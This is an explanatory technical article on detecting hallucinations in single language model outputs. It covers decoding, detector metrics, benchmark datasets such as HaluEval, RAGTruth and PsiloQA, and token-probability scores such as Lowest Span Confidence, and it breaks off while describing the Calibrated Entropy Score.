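# Hallucination Detection in Single Language Model Outputs: Methods and Their Limits

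## What a hallucination detector does and how it is scored

A large language model is a program that generates text piece by piece in reply to a prompt. Some statements in its answer may be false or have no support in the document the user supplied. Researchers call these statements hallucinations, and they usually read as smoothly as the rest of the answer. In October 2025 readers found non-existent academic sources and an invented court quotation in an A$440,000 report that the consultancy Deloitte had delivered to the Australian government. A hallucination detector takes an output, meaning one complete text generated in reply to a prompt, and scores how likely that output or some part of it is to be hallucinated. Most prompts have many possible outputs, and the main dispute in the field is how much a detector can learn from one of them.

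People often miss these errors, partly because a conversational style makes them more credible. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an online experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which 477 participants each sent one prompt to a supposed new health assistant and got false information back. Participants found the information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational, even when it claimed that ginger treats cancer better than chemotherapy. A small icon warning of possible errors did not lower trust. Trust fell only among participants who clicked a button to verify the answer, and nearly half of those who had the option did so. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) likewise found that a warm tone increased agreement with incorrect answers, and that some users always check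 facts while others never do. Because a general warning does little, a useful detector has to point to particular statements.

### How a model produces an output

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The text so far passes through a stack of layers, and at each layer the model represents every token by a list of numbers called its hidden state. The model uses the last token's final hidden state to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. A decoding rule picks one token and appends it to the text, and the process repeats. The probability the model gave the chosen token is called its token probability. The product of an output's token probabilities is the probability of the whole output.

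The decoding rule decides how much chance enters. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, and the result is the greedy output. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so a less likely token sometimes wins. A setting called temperature, T, reshapes the probabilities before the draw. If z(i) is the score of token i, its probability is

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σⱼ exp(z(j)/T).

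A low temperature concentrates probability on the top token, and a high one spreads it out. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example in which a customer-service model has four candidate tokens with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The last column below adds the chance that two independent samples choose different tokens at this position, which is one minus the sum of the squared probabilities.

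| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate case | Ask to clarify | Deny request | Two samples differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 24% |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | 53% |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | 68% |

Each chosen token becomes part of the context for the next one, so an early difference can make two outputs very different. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different 20-token continuations. Nearly all of them have negligible probability, but the rest can still contain different claims.

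Greedy decoding removes the random draw, but the same prompt can still produce different outputs. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the result, and that order depends on the hardware and on how many prompts the machine processes together. When two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show a case in which one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another run on the same question gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. They ran four models under twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. For the least stable model, accuracy on a small set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points in a common 16-bit number format and zero in a 32-bit format. *Inference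 for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a smaller check, with one prompt and the model Qwen3-8B, in which the greedy output changed from the 58th token onward when the prompt ran in a batch of eight copies and stayed the same in the three other batches tried. This check is too small to show how often such changes occur.

### False statements and unfaithful ones

The word "hallucination" covers two kinds of error. A statement is a factual error if it conflicts with the facts, and it is unfaithful if the source the model was given does not support it. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, a study of how benchmarks define and measure hallucination, point out that a statement can have either error without the other. Suppose a user asks a model to summarize a news article from 2018. The sentence "The United Kingdom is a member of the European Union" may be faithful to the article, but it is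 false today. If the model adds that London is the capital, and the article does not mention this, the addition is true but unfaithful.

Lack of support is also weaker than contradiction, since a source may not address the claim at all. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) points out that an annotator who asks only whether a reference answer supports each claim will mark correct details that the answer omits as hallucinations. A detector trained on such labels learns to flag extra detail. That may suit the operator of a summarising tool, but it is wrong for someone who wants to know what is true.

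Errors also differ in origin, since a model sometimes cannot give the right answer and sometimes can but gives a wrong one anyway. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, separated the two with short factual questions. For each question they generated one greedy answer and five samples at temperature 0.5. If none of the six was right, they attributed the failure to ignorance. If all six were right, they changed the prompt and asked again. The new prompt might contain wrong answers to other questions, a story about a weak student sitting a test, or just an instruction to be factual and precise. Across three models and two question sets, the models then gave wrong answers to between 4% and 24% of the questions they had answered correctly all six times. Even the instruction to be factual, with one worked example, produced errors on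 4% to 12% of them. One model that had correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean then placed it in the Pacific.

The distinction matters for repair. When Simhi and colleagues added another request for accuracy before the prompt, the models answered 9% to 51% of the second group correctly, depending on model and setting, compared with at most about 3% of the questions they originally could not answer. These percentages may not carry over to larger systems, because the models had only seven to nine billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the experiment excluded questions that a model answered correctly only some of the time. The method has more lasting relevance to detection, because it took six outputs to establish what the model could answer, and the words "Pacific Ocean" look the same whichever kind of error produced them.

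### What a detector receives

A detector receives at least the prompt and the text of the answer. Methods that use only text are commonly called "black-box", as in *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs 16 detectors on 17 datasets. The simplest of these methods asks the model to state its confidence. Gray-box methods also receive token probabilities. *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (2026) mentions two early examples: the likelihood of an answer adjusted for its length, and P(True), the probability that the model affirms the answer when prompted to verify it. White-box methods receive hidden states or other internal quantities, so they work only on models whose internals are accessible.

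Besides access to the model, a detector may receive outside sources, such as the document behind a summary or pages from a search, and further outputs sampled for the same prompt. Further samples can be combined with any degree of access, which is presumably why *RAGognizer* (2026) treats the need for several generations as a separate distinction. Each one also takes more computation, because the model has to answer again. In *OpenHalDet*, the methods that needed further samples used five additional outputs per prompt.

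These choices of input reflect competing views about where errors can be detected. Some researchers use token probabilities because they expect a model to give low probability to the words it makes up. Others train probes, small classifiers that take hidden states as input, because they think these states contain information about correctness that the text does not show. More sceptical researchers think signals from the generating model cannot replace a second reader or an outside source. Others compare several outputs because they expect invented details to change between samples and well-learned facts to recur. One such method is semantic entropy, which measures how widely the samples vary in meaning.

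A single output can also omit true claims that other outputs for the same prompt include. If a model is asked five times for the side effects of a drug, each output may list some real ones, omit others and add one that does not exist. The true claims are then spread across the outputs, and there may be no single output that contains them all. This can be called "distributed truth", though the term is not established. A flawless detector that receives one of the five outputs could mark every false claim in it, but could not supply the true claims that appear only in the other four. This would not lower its score, because the usual scores count only mistakes about the text it was given.

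### The level at which it flags

A detector may score the whole output or each sentence, claim, span or token. A claim is a short statement that a checker can judge true or false on its own, and a span is a continuous stretch of words. For example, the sentence "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won three Nobel Prizes" is wrong because she won two. An output-level detector should flag the whole text, without showing where the error is. A claim-level detector splits the sentence into claims about her birthplace, birth year and number of prizes, and flags the last. A span-level detector might flag "won three Nobel Prizes" or only "three", and a token-level detector would ideally flag only "three".

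Fine-grained judgments combine easily into coarse ones, as Belikova and Rykov note, but turning a verdict on a whole output into verdicts on its parts takes a further step. The same sentence can also get a different result depending on how a system splits it into claims. If the system treats Curie's birthplace and birth year as one claim, half of the sentence's claims are false, but if it separates them, a third are.

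### Scores and base rates

Researchers most often compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of hallucinated items that a detector flags against the share of correct items it flags, as the threshold for flagging moves from strict to lax. The area is the chance that the detector scores a random hallucinated item above a random correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

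For Llama-3.1-8B's answers to questions, *OpenHalDet* reports scores of 0.68 for the model's stated confidence, 0.76 for a measure based on token probabilities, and 0.81 for a probe on hidden states. On news summaries, the same detectors scored 0.56, 0.64 and 0.67. Only the probe was trained on labelled examples from each dataset, which gave it an advantage. On a smaller Llama model, the average score was 0.66 for each of the black-box, gray-box and white-box types, so deeper access to a model does not guarantee better detection.

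AUROC describes a ranking. To act on the ranking, somebody has to choose a threshold, and then it matters how common errors are. Take 1,000 claims of which 50 are false, and a detector that at its chosen threshold flags 80% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones. It flags 40 false claims and 95 true ones, 135 in all. Recall, the share of the false claims that it flags, is 80%. Precision, the share of its flags that are right, is 40 out of 135, or 30%. The F1 score combines precision P and recall R in their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), which stays low unless both are high; here it is 0.43. The same detector looks far better on a test set in which half of the claims are false:

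| | 50 of 1,000 claims false | 500 of 1,000 claims false |
|---|---|---|
| False claims flagged | 40 | 400 |
| True claims flagged | 95 | 50 |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 30% | 89% |
| F1 | 0.43 | 0.84 |

AUROC does not show this, because it depends only on how the scores of false claims compare with those of true claims, not on how many of each there are. Accuracy is an even worse guide. In the first column, the detector classifies 89.5% of the claims correctly, but a detector that never flagged anything would classify 95% correctly.

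Whether 30% precision is good enough depends on how the flags are used. A fact-checker who looks up only the flagged claims finds 40 of the 50 errors in 135 checks instead of 1,000, and only about 1.2% of the unflagged claims are false. But a system that automatically deletes every flagged claim would remove 95 true claims along with the 40 false ones. To reach 50% precision at the same recall, the detector could flag no more than about 4% of the true claims.

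For spans, F1 also depends on where people draw the boundaries. Belikova and Rykov took 154 English outputs in which several annotators had marked the hallucinated spans, and scored each annotator as if they were a detector, against the majority of the other annotators. The average F1 was 0.29 when only exact matches counted and 0.65 when overlapping characters counted. A detector with a character-level F1 of 0.65 on such data would agree with the majority about as well as another person does, and a score close to 1 would be a reason to check carefully how the labels were made.

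## The datasets on which detectors are trained and tested

To score a detector, researchers need answers in which someone has already marked what is false. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) separates benchmarks that measure how often models hallucinate from those that test detectors, though researchers now use both for detection. The origin of the false text matters more, because a detector that catches errors written deliberately by a person or a model may miss errors that occur in ordinary answers, and vice versa.

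### Errors written on purpose

The easiest way to get answers known to be false is to ask a model to write them. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) built *HaluEval* from existing datasets for question answering, dialogue and news summaries, taking 10,000 examples for each task. For the questions, they gave ChatGPT the right answer and some background knowledge, and told it to write a plausible but wrong answer. The instructions described several ways to go wrong, such as contradicting the background knowledge or misreading the question. ChatGPT wrote two false answers under differently worded instructions and then picked the more plausible one. In one example, the question is which party the man who opened the Royal Spa Centre in 1972 belonged to. The right answer is "Conservative", and ChatGPT's false answer is "Labour Party".

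*HaluEval* contains 30,000 false answers that ChatGPT was instructed to write, each paired with a correct one. The answers are labelled false because of that instruction, and no person checked each item. In the accompanying test, a model sees either the correct answer or the false one, chosen at random, and has to classify it. ChatGPT classified 62.6% of the question-answering items correctly, where guessing would give about 50%, so it often failed to recognise errors it had produced itself.

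TruthfulQA, built to measure how often models repeat human falsehoods, contains 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, with true and false reference answers written by people. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) test detectors on one true and one false reference answer per question, which gives 1,634 items, none written by a model. In *OpenHalDet*, Li and colleagues instead had models answer the questions and labelled those answers. Two scores reported on TruthfulQA may therefore be based on entirely different text.

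*MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies a more elaborate version of the HaluEval method to 10,000 questions from PubMedQA, a biomedical question set. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters received the question, the correct answer and the source text, and wrote a false answer within 10% of the correct one's length. Three other models then chose which of the two answers was more accurate. A false answer was classed as hard if all three models chose it, medium if two did, and easy if only one did. Another program checked that the true and false answers did not imply each other. If a false answer failed these checks, the Qwen model wrote another. After repeated failures, Pandit and colleagues kept the attempt most similar to the correct answer and classed it as easy.

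The best detector tested reached an F1 of only 0.625 on the hard items, partly because an item had to fool three models to count as hard. The labels also use "hallucination" more broadly than usual. About 76% of the false answers belong to a category called misinterpretation of the question. In the example for this category, the question is whether high-dose vitamin C improves survival in sepsis, and the answer is that vitamin C is water-soluble and plays a role in immune function. Another category covers incomplete answers, such as "Penicillin kills bacteria" in reply to a question about how penicillin treats strep throat. Both answers are true, so a detector that judged them claim by claim would rightly pass them and be marked wrong.

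Researchers can also make training data by inserting errors into otherwise correct answers. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues, 2025) explains that Mishra and colleagues trained FAVA, a model that marks and corrects errors, by having language models insert errors of several defined types into existing responses. This yields labels for individual spans without anyone having to search for the errors. Rykov and colleagues list the separate 902-item test set as automatically labelled in one place and human-annotated in another, while *MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025) lists its spans as human-annotated.

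All these sets contain falsehoods that models were asked to write, which may differ from models' ordinary mistakes. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) raise this objection in *RAGTruth*, and they instead paid people to look for errors in ordinary output.

### Errors that people marked in ordinary answers

RAGTruth concerns retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program fetches documents and a model writes its answer from them. Niu and colleagues collected 2,965 inputs: everyday questions with three passages each, business records to turn into descriptions, and news articles to summarise. Six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, responded once to each input, giving 17,790 answers. The prompts did not ask the models to make errors, but annotators found at least one error in 43% of the answers.

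One of the questions is how to prepare for an ultrasound. According to a retrieved passage, 3D ultrasounds are best performed between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy, and the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. The model merged the two and recommended "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures". The annotators marked those words as an evident conflict with the source. The other three categories were subtle conflicts, evident additions with no basis in the source, and subtle additions with no basis in the source. An addition counts as a hallucination even if it may be true, but Niu and colleagues gave such additions an extra tag so that users can treat them differently.

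Two annotators labelled each answer independently, and a third review followed where they differed considerably. They agreed on 91.8% of whole answers and 78.8% of spans. Raw agreement flatters the annotators, though, because two people who each flagged 43% of the answers at random would still agree on 51% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

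Kappa is 0 when annotators agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. The published figures for RAGTruth imply a kappa of about 0.83 for whole answers.

In RAGTruth, GPT-4 made at least one error in 14% of its answers and Mistral-7B in 66%, so a detector could do fairly well by recognising which model wrote an answer, without finding any error in it. The six models also date from 2023. *LUMINA* (2025) trains on 15,090 of the answers and tests on 2,700, and adds Llama 3 answers that other researchers had annotated. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) still tests on RAGTruth, but scores only whole answers, although the labels mark spans within them. It also uses DelucionQA, a smaller, human-labelled set of questions about car manuals.

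HaluEval also has a human-labelled part. Li and colleagues sampled three ChatGPT answers to each of 52,000 user queries and kept the 5,000 queries whose answers were least alike, because they expected invented content to vary between samples. Three people then judged a ChatGPT answer to each query and listed the hallucinated spans, and the majority verdict became the label. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.81. They found hallucinations in 977 answers, or 19.5%. Because the queries were selected for disagreement between answers, this figure does not describe ChatGPT's usual traffic.

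FELM, which Chen and colleagues published in 2023, contains ordinary model answers from several kinds of task, with factual errors marked. Niu and colleagues considered such earlier human-labelled datasets too small, and they wanted answers checked for errors against retrieved documents.

Mu-SHROOM, the competition described in *SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), extended human labelling to 14 languages. Teams had to detect hallucinations in the output of 38 models. The dataset has 499 answers for validation and 1,902 for testing, all labelled at span level. In its predecessor, *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024), five annotators judged each item and often disagreed about what counted as a hallucination. Mu-SHROOM therefore provides both "soft" labels, which give the share of annotators who marked each stretch of text, and "hard" labels, which classify it as hallucinated or not. With the soft labels,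 a detector can get credit for being uncertain about text on which the annotators disagreed.

### Labels from matching a reference answer

Many detection studies take their questions from TriviaQA, Natural Questions, SQuAD or CoQA, which researchers built to test question answering, not hallucination detection. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, and Natural Questions contains queries people typed into Google. SQuAD's questions are about a given passage, and its second version includes some that can't be answered from the passage. CoQA's questions form conversations. Each dataset has roughly 100,000 questions or more, with answers supplied by people.

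The researcher has a model answer the questions, compares each answer with the reference, and labels it correct if the two match and hallucinated if they don't. The number of labelled items depends on how many questions and models the researcher uses. The 2023 survey lists one detection set with just 250 questions from an open version of Natural Questions. The approach is cheap and, unlike the fixed collections, works on the output of any new model.

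Matching answers to a short reference can mislabel them. Suppose the question is where Marie Curie was born and the reference is "Warsaw". A program that searches for this word will reject "in the Polish capital", which is correct, and accept "in Warsaw, and she went on to win three Nobel Prizes", although she won two. A language model can do the comparison instead and will recognise the paraphrase, but the reference still doesn't tell it how many prizes she won.

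*OpenHalDet* uses GPT-4o-mini to label each model answer "correct", "hallucination" or "abstention", based on the question, any context and the reference answers. Li and colleagues then drop the abstentions, so the benchmark does not test how a detector handles "I don't know". They label only whole answers because they could not define smaller units consistently across question answering, code, mathematics and the benchmark's other tasks.

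### Labels made by models

A model that judges the answers can also write the questions and mark the errors. In HalluRAG, a dataset that *LUMINA* uses, GPT-4o wrote questions from Wikipedia sentences, three smaller models were given the relevant article and answered them, and GPT-4o assigned the labels. People then verified the labels.

Published accounts of HaluBench's origin differ. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe its items as freely generated answers that an automated judge from the company Patronus AI marked as pass or fail. Ravi and colleagues, who released the set in 2024, describe about 15,000 items drawn from existing question-answering sets, including HaluEval and RAGTruth, and say that GPT-4o produced many of the false answers by altering correct ones. Their account is the more reliable one because they made the dataset. Since many of its errors were therefore written on purpose,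 a good score on HaluBench is weak evidence that a detector catches the mistakes models make unprompted.

PsiloQA, the dataset that Rykov and colleagues introduce in *When Models Lie, We Learn*, uses errors that models make naturally and automates the rest of its construction. For one item, the pipeline retrieves a Wikipedia passage that begins by describing Lillian Richter (1915–2000) as an American lithographer. GPT-4o writes three questions of increasing difficulty, with reference answers. The easiest is "When was Lillian Richter born?", with the answer 1915. A second model, one of 24 in the study, answers without seeing the passage that she was born in 1932. GPT-4o then receives the passage, the question, the reference answer and this reply, and copies the reply with tags around whatever is inconsistent. Its instructions call for the shortest possible spans, so it should tag only "1932".

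Automatic filters then removed refusals, replies with faulty tags, and questions that were subjective or made no sense without the passage. This discarded 6,575 items and left 63,792 for training, 3,355 for validation and 2,897 for testing. Labelling with GPT-4o cost about $535, less than a cent per item. Rykov and colleagues estimate that human labelling of RAGTruth's question-answering part cost roughly $3,000, or about 50 cents per answer.

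To check the labels, three annotators marked 100 English items. The measure of agreement was intersection over union (IoU), the number of characters marked in both sets of labels divided by the number marked in at least one. If one annotator marks "1932" and another marks "in 1932", the IoU is 4/7, or 0.57. Pairs of annotators averaged 0.77. GPT-4o scored 0.71 against the combined marks of all three, so at least in English, it agrees with the annotators nearly as well as they agree with each other.

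Rykov and colleagues then trained mmBERT, a small multilingual model that reads the passage, the question and the reply, to predict the tags. On the English test items it reached an IoU of 0.71, compared with 0.46 for the best method based on token probabilities. Its IoU ranged from 0.49 in Czech to 0.77 in Persian, and it came first in 12 of the 14 languages. Training on all the languages together worked better than training on each one separately, except in English. The comparison with token probabilities favours mmBERT, which could find the right answer in the passage and had been trained on thousands of examples labelled by GPT-4o. In English it already agrees with GPT-4o about as well as the three people did, so there is little room to measure further progress on these labels.

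Test sets labelled by people give a fairer measure of whether the training helps. On Mu-SHROOM's English items, mmBERT scored 0.59 after training on the English part of PsiloQA and 0.40 after training on RAGTruth's questions. But PsiloQA's training set is larger, and Rykov and colleagues generated its answers with the same models that Mu-SHROOM used, so the gain cannot be attributed to label quality alone. On FAVA's test set, both versions scored only 0.14.

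### One output, one label

*OpenHalDet* gives a formal definition of the task that fits most of this work. A detector G takes a prompt Q and an output A and should return

G(Q, A) = 0 if A agrees in meaning with a truthful response T to Q, and 1 otherwise.

This definition suits questions with a single answer, such as a year of birth. If the question asks for a drug's side effects, two truthful responses may list different ones, and it is unclear which response A has to agree with. The definition also does not consider anything else the model might have written in reply to Q. The same is true of the labels in nearly all of these datasets, which apply to one output, either to the whole text or to spans in it. The last column of the table below shows what each dataset offers beyond that output.

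| Dataset | Level of label | Labelled items | Other material on the same prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, written errors | Whole answer | 30,000 | One correct answer |
| HaluEval, ordinary answers | Whole answer and spans | 5,000 | None |
| MedHallu | Whole answer | 10,000 | One correct answer and its source |
| RAGTruth | Span | 17,790 | Source and five other models' answers |
| PsiloQA | Span | 70,044 | Passage and one reference answer |
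| Mu-SHROOM | Span | 2,401 | Unlabelled answers in some languages |
| MUCH | Claim | 4,873 | Up to seven other labelled answers |

The labels do not record what an output leaves out, even though a source or a correct answer shows some of what it could have included. In the PsiloQA pipeline, the reply "Richter was an American artist" to a broad question about Richter's career would get no tags, although it omits her lithography and her work for the Works Progress Administration, both of which the passage mentions. If the reply added a true and relevant detail that the passage lacked, GPT-4o would be instructed to tag it. MedHallu does penalise incomplete answers, but it gives each answer a single label and does not list what is missing.

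RAGTruth comes closer to providing a set of outputs, and its annotators saw all six answers on one page. But each answer comes from a different model, so they do not show how one model's answers vary. Mu-SHROOM generated several outputs per question, picked one by hand for labelling, and released the rest as unlabelled training data, a total of 3,351 items in English, Spanish, French and Chinese. Some of the Chinese items repeat a question. Researchers would have to label these outputs before they could study whether they contain true claims that the chosen answer lacks.

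MUCH is the clearest exception. Dentan and colleagues took about 200 Mu-SHROOM questions in each of four languages and had four models answer each question at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, which gave eight answers per question and 6,448 in all. A simple program split the answers into short claims at punctuation marks and common function words. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 then judged each claim using excerpts from a Wikipedia page. The kappa between the two models was 0.75, compared with 0.80 between two people on a sample. Dentan and colleagues kept only the answers on which the two models agreed about every claim. On a sample of these, the kappa was 0.92 between two people, and 0.82 and 0.85 between each person and the models.

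The filter makes the labels cleaner but leaves, on average, only about six of the eight answers to each question. The discarded answers were also much longer, with about 8.5 claims each compared with 4.3 in those that remain, and one would expect long answers to contain true claims that the others lack. Dentan and colleagues had no reason to keep the sets complete, because they designed MUCH for methods that score a single answer and regard repeated generation as requiring too much computation for practical use. Each model contributes at most two answers to a question, and the average answer is only about 25 tokens long. MUCH can still be used to check whether a true claim in one answer is absent from another, but it does not record true claims that all eight answers omit.

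## The view that token probabilities reveal errors

Among the single-answer detectors that MUCH can test, those that use token probabilities need the least computation. They are based on the idea that a model gives nearly all the probability to one next token when it has learned a fact well, and spreads it over several when it has to guess. After "Marie Curie was born in", for example, a model that has learned the fact might give "Warsaw" a probability of 0.95, while one that has not might give "Warsaw" 0.35, "Kraków" 0.30 and "Paris" 0.15. On this view, a low token probability marks a place where the model had little relevant information.

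Token probabilities are appealing in large part because using them takes little extra computation. The model has already computed them when it finishes an answer, so the detector needs no labelled examples, second model or further outputs. In *Lowest Span Confidence*, Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) timed two approaches on 100 questions. Generating one answer per question, with its probabilities, took 11.2 seconds in total. Generating seven answers per question took 30.7 seconds, and loading and running a second model to compare their meanings raised the total to 55.8 seconds.

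Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* that some companies that sell access to their models do not return these probabilities. Others return only some. For OpenAI's models, Villani and colleagues worked with the 20 most probable tokens at each step. A user who gets none can run an open model over the finished text and compute that model's probability for each token. This measures how probable the words are under a different model, which may have learned different facts.

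### Four basic scores

Suppose an output has T tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_T. Its sequence log-probability is the logarithm of the probability of the whole output:

log P = Σᵢ log pᵢ.

Almost every token lowers this sum, so long outputs look worse than short ones. Perplexity corrects for length by averaging:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σᵢ log pᵢ).

Perplexity is 1 if every token had probability 1, and 2 if every token had probability 0.5. The minimum token probability is the lowest pᵢ in the output.

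Mean token entropy also takes account of the tokens that the model did not choose. The entropy at one position is

h = −Σᵥ p(v) log p(v),

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and the detector averages h over the output. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads. A chosen token with probability 0.30 might have a single rival at 0.70, which gives an entropy of 0.61, or 70 rivals at 0.01 each, which gives 3.58. The other three scores treat these two positions alike.

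A model might output "Marie Curie was born in Kraków in 1867", with one token per word and probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.99, 0.98, 0.30, 0.95 and 0.90. "Kraków", the only false word, has by far the lowest probability, yet the perplexity is about 1.20, close to the minimum of 1. With "Warsaw" at 0.95 instead, it would be 1.04. The gap narrows in a longer text. In an 80-token answer whose other tokens all have probability 0.97, the perplexity is 1.05 with the false sentence and 1.03 with the true one. Qiao and colleagues call this dilution. The minimum token probability stays at 0.30 however long the answer is, but an unusual word in a correct statement can bring it just as low.

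### Lowest Span Confidence

Qiao and colleagues designed Lowest Span Confidence (LSC) as a compromise between the average and the minimum. Their first version, from January 2026, averaged the probabilities in every run of three tokens and took the lowest average. The revised version works with whole words. It first decodes the tokens into text and splits the text at spaces, so that a name the model wrote in several pieces becomes one word again. It averages the token probabilities within each word, then averages each word's result with the next word's, and keeps the lowest of these pair averages. For the sentence about Curie the pairs are:

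| Pair | Average |
|---|---|
| Marie Curie | 0.985 |
| Curie was | 0.975 |
| was born | 0.980 |
| born in | 0.985 |
| in Kraków | 0.640 |
| Kraków in | 0.625 |
| in 1867 | 0.925 |

The score is 0.625, and the lowest pair also shows roughly where the error is. Because each average covers two words, one improbable word between two near-certain ones cannot pull the score much below 0.5, but two improbable words in a row can. In one RAGTruth answer, a model wrote that France "opposed Indian involvement in the Vietnam War", although the source said that India had opposed American involvement. LSC picked out "opposed Indian" and ranked the answer among the most suspicious 0.1%, while perplexity ranked it in the less suspicious half.

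Averaging within words can make an uncertain guess look safer. If the model in the example had written "Kraków" as "Kra" with probability 0.30 and "ków" with 0.99, the word would average 0.645 and the lowest pair would rise to 0.80. The guess about the city is the same, but the score is higher because the ending of the name was easy to predict. The exact word boundaries also matter less than the design suggests. When Qiao and colleagues divided the same probabilities into groups of random sizes, the average AUROC on short questions fell only from 0.799 to 0.788.

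### How the one-output scores compare

The main comparison in *Lowest Span Confidence* uses four models of seven to nine billion parameters on Natural Questions, TriviaQA, SQuAD and CoQA. Qiao and colleagues also scored 899 RAGTruth answers and the 847 answers in FELM, which are mostly longer. The first column below gives the average over the sixteen combinations of model and question set. All figures are AUROC.

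| Score | Short questions | RAGTruth | FELM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Minimum token probability | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Lowest word | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Lowest pair of words (LSC) | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Lowest sentence average | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.58 |

On short questions, LSC clearly beats perplexity and the minimum token probability, but the lowest single-word probability does just as well. Pairing words helps on RAGTruth, presumably because a long answer nearly always contains some improbable word, even without an error, but averaging over whole sentences helps more. On FELM, mean token entropy reached 0.63, ahead of every score in the table. The best unit to average over therefore depends on the kind of text, and a user may not know in advance which unit to choose.

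Even the better RAGTruth figures leave most errors undetected. Qiao and colleagues measured how many hallucinated answers LSC caught at a threshold where it wrongly flagged 10% of the correct answers. They classed a hallucinated answer as high-confidence if its perplexity was no higher than the median for the same model's correct answers. LSC caught 9.4% of the high-confidence hallucinations and 14.7% of the others, while flagging a random tenth of all answers would catch 10%. One missed answer gave invented instructions for baking hard-boiled eggs in an oven. Both LSC and perplexity ranked it among the least suspicious 1% or so.

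### Why perplexity can do worse than guessing

For Llama-2-7B, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.388 on SQuAD and 0.323 on CoQA, while LSC scored between 0.83 and 0.85 on both. An AUROC below 0.5 here means that correct answers tended to have higher perplexity than wrong ones. Qiao and colleagues do not explain why. The most likely cause is a combination of answer length and labelling.

In both datasets the model receives a passage, and the reference answers are usually short. A long reply that copies the passage or repeats the question consists mostly of predictable tokens, so its perplexity is low. But a long reply is likely to fail the comparison with a short reference, even if it is right. One of the paper's rules accepts an answer only if its word overlap with the reference, measured by an F1 score called ROUGE-L, is at least 0.5. A model answered a question about the industry centred in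 Bedfordshire with "The British lace industry", and the reference was "lace". The reply contains the whole reference, so recall is 1, but only one of its four words matches, so precision is 0.25. The F1 is 0.4, so this rule counts the reply as wrong.

The first version of the paper lists a perplexity of 0.13 for that reply and 0.32 for "Greta and Tony", a correct answer to a question about two children's names. These figures must be logarithms, since perplexity cannot be below 1. The short, correct answer looks less certain, partly because the model could equally well have begun with "Tony".

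Results from other experiments fit this explanation. Villani and colleagues labelled answers with a language model that they told to be lenient about format, and they included five examples in each prompt, which probably kept the answers short. Perplexity scored 0.65 on SQuAD and 0.69 on CoQA with Llama-3-8B, and 0.75 and 0.66 with GPT-4o-mini. The models also differ, so these results don't isolate the effect of the labels. Qiao and colleagues found perplexity above chance on both datasets with Gemma-2 and Mistral, so the reversal also depends on how the model answers.

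Answer length may also inflate LSC's results. Longer answers have more chances to contain a low pair. At a threshold that catches 80% of the wrong answers to short questions, LSC wrongly flags 30% of the correct answers in the shortest quarter and 71% in the longest. If the labelling rule marks many long answers as wrong, a score that penalises length will do well without detecting any errors. This may explain some of LSC's large lead on SQuAD and CoQA, but the experiments do not separate the effect of length from real error detection.

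### The Calibrated Entropy Score

Villani and colleagues at JPMorganChase proposed the Calibrated Entropy Score (CES) in May 2026. It combines the average and highest token entropy of an output. They frame detection as a hypothesis test, where the null hypothesis is that the output's token entropies come from the same distribution as those of correct outputs.

To estimate this distribution, the user needs a calibration set, meaning outputs that a person or another model has already judged. The method discards the hallucinated ones and pools the token entropies of the rest. Let F(z) be the share of the pooled entropies that are no greater than z. For a new output with mean entropy h̄ and highest entropy h_max,

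CES = √(F(h̄) × F(h_max)).

If an output's mean entropy is higher than 70% of the pooled entropies and its highest entropy is higher than 98% of them, the score is √(0.70 × 0.98), or 0.83. The detector rejects the null hypothesis and flags the output when the score exceeds a chosen threshold. Converting entropies to these percentages puts models with different typical entropies on one scale.

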